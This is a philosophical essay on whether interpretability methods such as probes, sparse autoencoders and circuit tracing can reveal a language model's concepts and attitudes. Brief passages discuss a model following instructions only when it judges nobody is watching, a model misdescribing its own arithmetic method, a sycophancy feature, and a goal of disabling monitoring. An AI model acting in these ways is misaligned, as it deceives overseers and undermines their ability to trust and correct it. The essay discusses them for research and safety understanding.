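Restoring the last layer worked well, as expected, because the model produces its answer right after that layer. Less expectedly, certain activations in a middle layer also mattered a great deal. Altering that layer so that the model answered "Rome" also led it to advise people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the Eiffel Tower.

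Chalmers notes that this method relies almost entirely on use. But it measures only a small part of a belief's use, its effect on one answer. The altered model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It also handled "cheese" and the French word "fromage" separately, as if the change affected words rather than what they stand for. Models often fail to update what logically follows from an edited fact, so a method can find the place that controls an answer without finding a belief.

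More recent work also counts against the idea that a fact has a single location. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. Causal tracing is now used mainly to test specific hypotheses. It is slow and can't reveal thoughts that researchers aren't already looking for.

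### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of things to look for. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. If x is a vector of activations, the autoencoder looks for directions d₁, d₂, … and strengths a₁, a₂, … such that

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

with nearly all the strengths equal to zero. A simple version of the training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty for the total strength of the active features. The hope is that each direction will then correspond to a single concept.

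In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Chalmers puts this vector's length at over 10,000 numbers. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning that could be put into words, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The set of features also had gaps, covering only a little over half of London's boroughs.

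One feature in Claude was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw pictures of it, and sometimes for other bridges. When researchers increased the feature's activation, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. In this case, the feature's causes and effects indicate nearly the same content.

The agreement matters because the autoencoder's training doesn't test what a feature does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that features are less vulnerable than probes to the objection that the model might not use them, since features come from the model's own activations rather than from labels chosen by researchers. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction of those activations, which could include information that later layers don't use. Only turning a feature up or down shows whether it affects the model's behaviour.

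A feature can have clear effects without being a concept. Chalmers discusses a sycophancy feature that is active when the model flatters people. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so this feature may be more like a character trait.

As of November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still count learned features among the main tools in the field, but sparse autoencoders have competitors. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that features built from neurons that are active together steered three families of models better than features from sparse autoencoders did.

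### When the labels disagree

Researchers can't inspect millions of features by hand, so they usually have another language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels written this way with two kinds based on a feature's effects. For one, they calculated which tokens the feature's direction makes more likely. For the other, they turned the feature up and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

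The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the first test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the second, the researchers turned up the feature while the model under study generated text, then did the same with two random features. A judge had to say which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on inputs did better on the first test, and labels based on effects did better on the second. The gaps varied in size, and the largest were between 15 and 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of label generally gave the best results on both tests.

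Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two sorts of label by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other, and for another 23 the labels described complementary aspects. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. The first three rows of this table come from their paper, and the fourth is a single neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe.

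| Unit | Label from what activates it | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Competition in business and finance | War |
| Feature | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| Feature | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection and purpose |
| Neuron | A description that doesn't mention John | The word "John" |

The first feature promotes talk of war when the topic is business, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". We couldn't learn this from either label alone, but together they describe a small part of a role, roughly that the model should make "war" more likely in a text about business rivalry.

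We still can't conclude that the feature represents war. Anyone who understands "trade war" knows that it doesn't imply that soldiers are fighting. To find out whether the feature carries the concept of war or only the word, we would have to test whether turning it up makes the model predict battles and casualties. Labels based on effects come from lists of tokens, so they tend to describe the most immediate and easily measured effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may fail for features that no token expresses well.

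They also found features that could not be labelled from inputs because no available text had activated them. In some autoencoders, up to 29% of features were "dead" in this sense. The researchers wrote new prompts using the tokens that these features promoted. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features sampled from the residual stream, but only 9% of those sampled from inside the layers. A disposition can exist even if the conditions for it never arise, and a method based only on recorded inputs will miss such dispositions.

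### Following the steps

Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, maps the connections between states. The researchers replace parts of the model with a stand-in that gives nearly the same results but is made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and keep the strongest links, which form a graph leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. They then alter features in the original model to test whether the links are real.

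Goldstein and Levinstein report that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separately stored facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, it gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Before writing a line of verse, it also activates features for words that could rhyme at the end. It activates the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate circuits put the result into the right language. Sharing features across languages is much closer to what we expect of a concept than handling "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

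In November 2025, a group at Transluce simplified the method by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons, without a stand-in. In a standard test, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the choice between singular and plural verbs. In the task with cities, states and capitals, small groups of neurons carried out particular steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

The most complete example is older and concerns addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit n. On a twelve-hour clock, for instance, 8 plus 7 is 3. The network placed each number a at the angle 2πa/n on a circle. It could then combine two numbers with the formula

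cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the corresponding one for sines, which give the position of the sum of two angles. Early in training the network had only memorised the sums it had seen. A test on those sums alone would not have distinguished memory from a general method, but looking at the mechanism did. The network also avoids Kripke's problem of finitude, because modular addition has only n² possible sums and researchers can check them all. Ordinary addition has infinitely many.

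A trace of a large model describes what happens with one prompt. To say that a state has a certain inferential role, we would need to know what it does in many combinations with other states, including combinations that no prompt has yet produced.

### Does a single neuron have a role?

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed to have no single role. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

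*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that much of this evidence had been misread. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata admits that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is regarded as one job. One neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs as well, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

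A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the role itself. It examines what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and treats the similarity of the texts that activate the neuron as secondary. Given short descriptions of neurons, a language model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

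That last result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 models, allowing the same rise in error in each, and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token grows from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if we could describe each of these neurons in a sentence, it might still be very hard to say what they do together.

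Shone and Dunlap reached a conclusion similar to Cammarata's by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Their "John" neuron, for example, is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Gospel writer. It seems to mix software with scripture if we look only at its inputs, but it always has the same effect on the output.

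However, the neuron does add a name. If it represents anything, it presumably represents the word "John" and not either of the two things the word refers to. A low rate of unrelated outputs therefore shows that neurons have consistent effects, which is a good start for a theory of roles, but it doesn't show that each neuron carries a concept. Inferentialists don't need each neuron to carry one anyway. Block assigned a role to whatever state has the right causes and effects, so if a hundred neurons together have the causes and effects of a concept, the role belongs to them as a group.

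Practical results suggest that it helps to consider both a state's causes and its effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as methods that need training, and the neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did. Probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, usually detected it better still.

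### "Kill humans" and "don't kill humans"

Suppose we had a perfect list of the concepts active in a model at some moment, and it included KILL and HUMANS. Chalmers points out that the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also couldn't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" using such a list, because concepts form a thought only when they combine in a certain way.

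Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. If the model has read that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France, the first two probes find the names and countries, and the third matches Greg with Italy and Anna with France. The method worked only for a small, artificial range of facts.

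Identifying a proposition doesn't show whether a model believes it, wants it to be true or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers gives the example of a system that handles loan applications, where it matters a great deal whether the system believes that Australians are unsuccessful or has this as a goal. He therefore proposes "propositional interpretability", which aims to identify a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. He sets it the challenge of "thought logging", which means listing all of a system's most important attitudes as they come and go. Part of a chess program's log might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

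No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining is arguably also committed to "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" and countless similar claims. Chalmers suggests logging only currently active attitudes, which are in a network's activations, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion. A log of activations alone would leave out standing beliefs, which are in the weights.

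The steps that some models write out before answering may not be a reliable log of this kind. Chalmers cites evidence that they often misdescribe why a model gave its answer, and they probably leave out many of its attitudes. Another approach is to train a language model to take in a second model's activations and answer questions about them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe these "activation oracles", developed in 2026, as a way to find problems that fine-tuning has introduced. Oracles can answer much more open questions than probes can. However, like a probe, an oracle might base its answers on information that the examined model never uses.

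How a system uses a state seems essential for telling one attitude from another. A robot that believes the door is locked and wants to go through will look for the key, whereas a robot that wants the door to be locked will turn the key if it finds the door unlocked. Evidence that the door is unlocked should remove the first robot's belief but prompt the second robot to act. Methods that measure only correlation have trouble making this distinction, because a state that is active whenever doors are locked could be a belief that they are locked, while the goal of having them locked may be active exactly when they are unlocked.

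Chalmers allows us to log a system's attitudes whether or not it is conscious. He proposes "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, since it represents the temperature and has a target. A defender of phenomenal intentionality could accept such a log as a way to predict what a model will do, but deny that it records any real thoughts.

### Measuring a role

A method based on inferential roles would measure how states with content combine to produce other states with content. Probes connect a state with something in the input, while causal tracing and amplification connect it with words in the output. Circuit tracing records connections between internal states, but it doesn't yet show which of those connections hold regardless of topic.

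Block's example of the arrow suggests a further test. To find out whether a state means "if … then", researchers would combine it with a state for P, see whether a state for Q follows, and check the arrow's other effects in the same way. They would repeat this with many contents, including combinations nobody has written down. If the same state passes every time, its effects do not depend on familiar phrases.

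The same approach could separate "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". A state for "don't" should block plans that the rest of the thought would otherwise lead to, so removing it should make the model more likely to pursue them. (Researchers would want to try this on a harmless example.)

The method could test the steps of an addition. If a model adds 68 and 57 in columns, it should have a state for the 1 carried from the units. Erasing that state should produce 115 specifically. A model that has memorised the sum, or adds in some other way, would not make this particular mistake.

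Such experiments would measure dispositions more directly than any test on a person can, because researchers can create combinations of states that would never occur on their own. But to see whether Q follows from P, researchers must already know which states stand for P and Q. They could use probes to identify some simple states and then use roles to interpret the rest, as two-tier theories do. Or they could try to interpret all the states at once by their connections, as Lewis proposed to do with Karl, but they would then have to find out whether more than one interpretation fits.

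## Would reading a model by its roles give a single answer?

For a very small network, researchers can check every interpretation and count how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Two inputs allow only four cases, so the only room for dispute is over how the network computes its output.

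One method is to check that at least one of the inputs A and B is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether A is true without B, then whether B is true without A, and to accept if either holds.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | true | false | true |
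| false | true | true | false | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false | false | false |

Researchers can look for such a method in two ways. One way is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when they remove everything else, and then work out which logical step each neuron performs. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each and 45,543 in all. The other way is to start with a method and search for neurons that match its intermediate steps, even when the researchers alter those neurons' activity. Méloux and colleagues tried two methods, and both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

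The totals would be even higher if they included reinterpretations like Putnam's. If low activations stood for "true" instead of high ones, an "and" gate would become an "or" gate, as with the electronic gate that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. Méloux and colleagues set by convention which activations stood for "true" and didn't count such swaps.

Larger networks had more interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with methods. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the interpretations to one. The number fell when a network had to compute several logical functions at once, up to about four. This fits the inferentialist's hope that a richer role leaves fewer interpretations open, but having fewer spare neurons in a busier network could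 also explain the drop.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers have found different circuits for the same task there too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts that do the same job, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), circuits for the same task hardly overlapped, and each could perform it alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) covers three families of models and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

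The 85 circuits conflict only if we say of each that it is how the network computes its answer. Several circuits can each be enough to produce the answer, just as either of two bridges is enough to get people across a river. Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They also point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that use different basic quantities and predict the same results.

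### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

Researchers who start with a method often use a standard called causal abstraction. On this standard, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the matching steps of the algorithm. Suppose a model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name. If we change that record from "second" to "first", the algorithm outputs "Kristi", and we can check whether changing the corresponding state in the model makes it do the same.

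To make the corresponding change, researchers need a way to find the record among the model's activations. Let h be the activations at one layer for this prompt, and h* the activations for a prompt in which the first person is the giver. An alignment map φ rewrites each list of activations in two parts, u for the record and v for everything else:

φ(h) = (u, v) and φ(h*) = (u*, v*)

The researchers put the second prompt's record into the first prompt's activations, which gives

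h′ = φ⁻¹(u*, v)

and let the model finish from there. The score for a map is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can't show which algorithm a network uses if φ can be as complicated as we like. Under fairly mild assumptions, some map will perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that each layer can be set to produce any given answer. Roughly, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that lead the network to that answer, so the map itself carries out the algorithm we wanted to attribute to the network.

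Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In the task with the two names, they found maps with a perfect score for language models whose weights were still random. They also matched the algorithm to two small models that never learned the task. In a different task, with a much smaller random network, the score was over 80%.

The theorem is very close to Newman's objection to Russell, with a network's states in place of relations and an algorithm in place of a pattern. If we allow any map, some states will fit. The usual remedies are also similar. Lewis restricted interpretations to natural properties, and interpretability researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance as it learned. This is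 some reason to trust linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn it into a formal argument, and other researchers have found concepts that networks seem to encode non-linearly.

Another result suggests that whether a map works on unfamiliar names is a better test than whether it is simple. The complicated maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names that weren't in their training data. If a map had found where a model records who is giving, it should work for Greg and Anna as well as for Juana and Kristi.

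### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another set works like a memorised table and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it instead described column addition, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

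The researchers tested this account by suppressing features. Without the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, it should have answered 92 without the feature for a number ending in 9, but it answered 91. So the account is probably broadly right but missing some details.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside sums. It helps the model predict when an astronomical observation will end and in which year a journal published its 36th volume. In the journal example, replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998. There is good reason to think that a state that contributes the same step to several different tasks has an inferential role.

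In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a different account of how three mid-sized models add. They find that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a line for size with circles for repeating patterns, such as the last digit. The models then add by rotation, much as the small network for modular addition does. Anthropic's researchers think this account largely agrees with their own, since the line corresponds to the rough estimate they describe and a circle with ten positions corresponds to the table of last digits. But some features they found, such as one for numbers that start with 9, don't fit the helix. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels, or different mechanisms in different models.

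Both accounts explain how a model adds small numbers. Anthropic's researchers examined features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Their findings fit both addition and a quus-like function that matches addition for numbers up to 99 but gives different results for larger ones.

We should learn more from knowing the mechanism than from a list of correct answers, but we do so only for the half that finds the last digit. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so a table with a hundred entries gives the right last digit for numbers of any length. The other half, the rough estimate, has to be within 5 of the correct answer to pick out the right number with that last digit. This allows an error of 5% for a sum near 100, but only one part in two billion for a sum near ten billion. A model can hardly add long numbers this way, so if it gets them right,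 it must be using another method, such as writing out the columns.

To show that a model computes plus for long numbers, we would therefore have to study the step that it repeats. We could take a single column from the middle of a long sum, with the digit carried into it, and see whether the model treats it like any other column. We could also look for a state that records the column's position, and test whether changing that state affects what happens to a carried 1. It was far-fetched that a woman adding on paper might "quarry" instead of carrying, because she has no column counter. But a language model does keep track of each token's position in a text, so a rule that stops working after twenty columns is a serious possibility.

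If the step did not depend on position, we would have good reason to expect the model to add correctly well beyond the sums we had tried. We still couldn't rule out a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for the model to take in, because nothing the model does could be evidence for or against it.

### Readings that never disagree

Quus-like functions thus raise two problems, depending on where they depart from addition, and so do rival readings in general. Some rival readings predict the same behaviour in every situation that could arise, while others agree only on the inputs someone has tested.

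| Rival readings | Where their predictions differ |
|---|---|
| Two methods for "exclusive or" in the same network | Nowhere |
| The ordinary referents of "5" and "125", or the same referents swapped | Nowhere |
| Addition, or a function that differs only for numbers too long for the model to take in | Nowhere the model can reach |
| Addition, or a function that drops the carried 1 after twenty columns | Long sums |
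| A goal of following instructions, or of following them while someone is watching | Situations in which the model judges that nobody is watching |

The last two rows matter most for safety. An evaluator who credits a model with the goal of following instructions may be right on every test that the model recognises as a test, but wrong when the model is in use. This is the ordinary scientific problem of predicting new cases from old ones, and philosophers' arguments about permutations neither solve it nor make it worse. More varied tests and a better understanding of the model's mechanism can both reduce it.

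There is good evidence for doubting that reading a model by its roles would give a single answer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different versions of the same task, such as sentences with different syntax. Across 136 pairs of versions, drawn from four tasks and three models, a circuit from one version carried over to the other in fewer than half of the pairs. A researcher who had studied only one version might have thought she understood the whole task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible analysis choices and finds that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, however, finds that circuits obtained by varying the inputs are interchangeable. So when two teams report different circuits, they need to test whether the difference affects anything the model does.

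Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers only harmless rivals, meaning algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it doesn't imply that we could read a network that adds correctly as one that drops a carried 1. But harmless rivals may start to give different answers from each other if someone retrains the network or removes some of its neurons.

### What goes into a thought log

Chalmers hopes that researchers will be able to log a system's thoughts. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, questions whether there is one correct log. Following Quine and Davidson, it argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may rationalise a system's behaviour and internal organisation equally well, even if the system is ideally rational. The log's contents would then depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must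 either give up interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one set of attitudes.

Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of indeterminacy. Suppose an interpreter records in a log that a chess program has the goal of winning and judges that a certain queen move will win. A second interpreter swaps "win" and "lose" in every entry, including those about what checkmate achieves, so that in her log the program has the goal of losing and judges that the move will lose. Both logs predict the same moves. Davidson compared such alternatives to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

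It would still be a serious mistake to read a Celsius thermometer as Fahrenheit. According to the abstract, whether we can trust a system seems to depend on its beliefs and desires. With a similar swap, a system that wants to help people and believes its advice will help them would be described as wanting to harm them and believing its advice will harm them. Its advice would be the same, but anyone who took the second log at face value would shut the system down. Logs therefore need a fixed scheme of interpretation, and the choice of scheme need not be arbitrary. Causal constraints like Lewis's favour the ordinary scheme, since the state we label "win" responds to wins. If an interpreter swaps only some entries, her log will eventually predict different actions, and we can test those predictions.

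On an online forum, readers of Chalmers's paper raised a different objection, that a log of attitudes leaves out differences in mechanism. Two networks might both store the claim that it is raining, and both accept "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". The first has also stored the longer claim and looks it up, while the second works it out from the claim about rain, using a general mechanism for "or". A log would list the same belief for both, but if we erased the claim about rain, only the second network would stop accepting the longer claim.

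The objection succeeds against a bare list of attitudes. It is less of a problem for a log based on roles, because the two networks differ in what follows from what, which is the difference that matters to an inferentialist. Chalmers's ideal log would also record this difference, since it includes the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. He is a pluralist about explanation and accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better. But he claims that people can understand attitudes, that attitudes give the system's reasons, and that they apply to systems whose mechanisms have little in common.

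Some readers also doubted that propositions are the natural unit for describing a network, since much of human thought consists of images and sensations. Chalmers allows for attitudes towards contents that are more like maps than sentences, such as a mouse's representation of the places around it. Including such contents lets the log cover more kinds of thought, but makes its entries harder to write down.

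### From mechanisms to minds

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) doubt that studying mechanisms will reveal a model's mental states. They do think ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and knowledge, but they infer this mainly from what it does in conversation. In their view, finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains the full rules of grammar, but who usually puts sentences together with shortcuts and checks them against the rules only now and then. Someone who examined her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts, although she is following the rules. Cappelen and Dever then change the example so that the rules are outside her head, either with a linguist who corrects her or in the habits of her community. On this view, Claude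 may be following the rule for addition even though its circuit consists of shortcuts, because its training on human texts favoured shortcuts that give correct sums.

This is an attractive way to explain why a wrong answer from Claude counts as a mistake, but we can't use it to predict when Claude will make one. That depends on the shortcuts, so predicting failures on long numbers still requires studying them. The texts also don't determine what the rule requires for sums that nobody has ever written down.

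Cappelen and Dever use the example of a neuron in a network that identifies animals to show that finding a representation isn't sufficient. Researchers construct the image that activates the neuron most and say that it looks like a dog's snout. But the image is a pattern of pixels that the researchers call a snout. Something has to make the network's state about snouts, and the researchers' tools don't show what does. Similarly, if a group of your neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle, it wouldn't follow that you were thinking of Argentina.

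Cappelen and Dever are right that a picture or a label doesn't give a state its content. A role theorist would instead ask whether snouts activate the neuron, whether the neuron makes the network more likely to answer "dog", and whether it does so through the steps we would expect of a belief about snouts. The Argentina-shaped pattern would fail this test because it doesn't lead to thoughts about South America. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings about mechanisms could support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument, and inferentialism is one attempt to supply that argument.

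Chalmers's reply avoids the dispute about minds by proposing generalized attitudes, which require neither a mind nor consciousness. If these attitudes help us predict and explain what a system will do, a safety researcher can use them without first deciding whether the system believes or wants anything in the full sense. This seems enough for her purposes, because a model with the generalized goal of disabling its monitoring is dangerous whether or not it experiences having that goal.

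If content requires experience, however, a log of generalized attitudes leaves out what the system really thinks, if it thinks anything. John Searle distinguished a thirsty person from a lawn that is "thirsty" because nobody has watered it. Both descriptions support predictions, but only the person wants to drink. Someone who accepts the determinacy argument would say that we might log a model as adding without settling whether it means plus, quus or nothing at all.

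Cappelen and Dever doubt that the line between real and borrowed content is so clear. A woman who thinks quarks come in three colours got that content from the language she learned, and the contents of her perceptions depend on how her species evolved. They argue that if content with an outside origin isn't real, people have little real content either. A defender of phenomenal intentionality would answer that the origin doesn't matter, and that the woman's thought has real content because of what it is like for her to think it.

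Chalmers also considers logging a system's conscious states, but expects this to be harder because it would need a scientific theory of how computation gives rise to experience. He suggests that logging the thoughts of a conscious, reflective AI system could one day violate its privacy. We could not tell from a log of generalized attitudes whether we had reached that point.
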